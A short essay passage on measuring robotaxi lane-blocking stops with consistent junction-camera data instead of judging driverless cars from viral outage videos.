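Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, argues that people should judge driverless cars by consistent data over millions of miles rather than by one viral video. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions from pictures of the outage, and also a reason to collect the same kind of data on stops. A city could start by placing cameras at a sample of junctions, counting the robotaxis and human-driven cars that block a moving lane for more than two minutes, and dividing each count by the number of cars of that type that pass.
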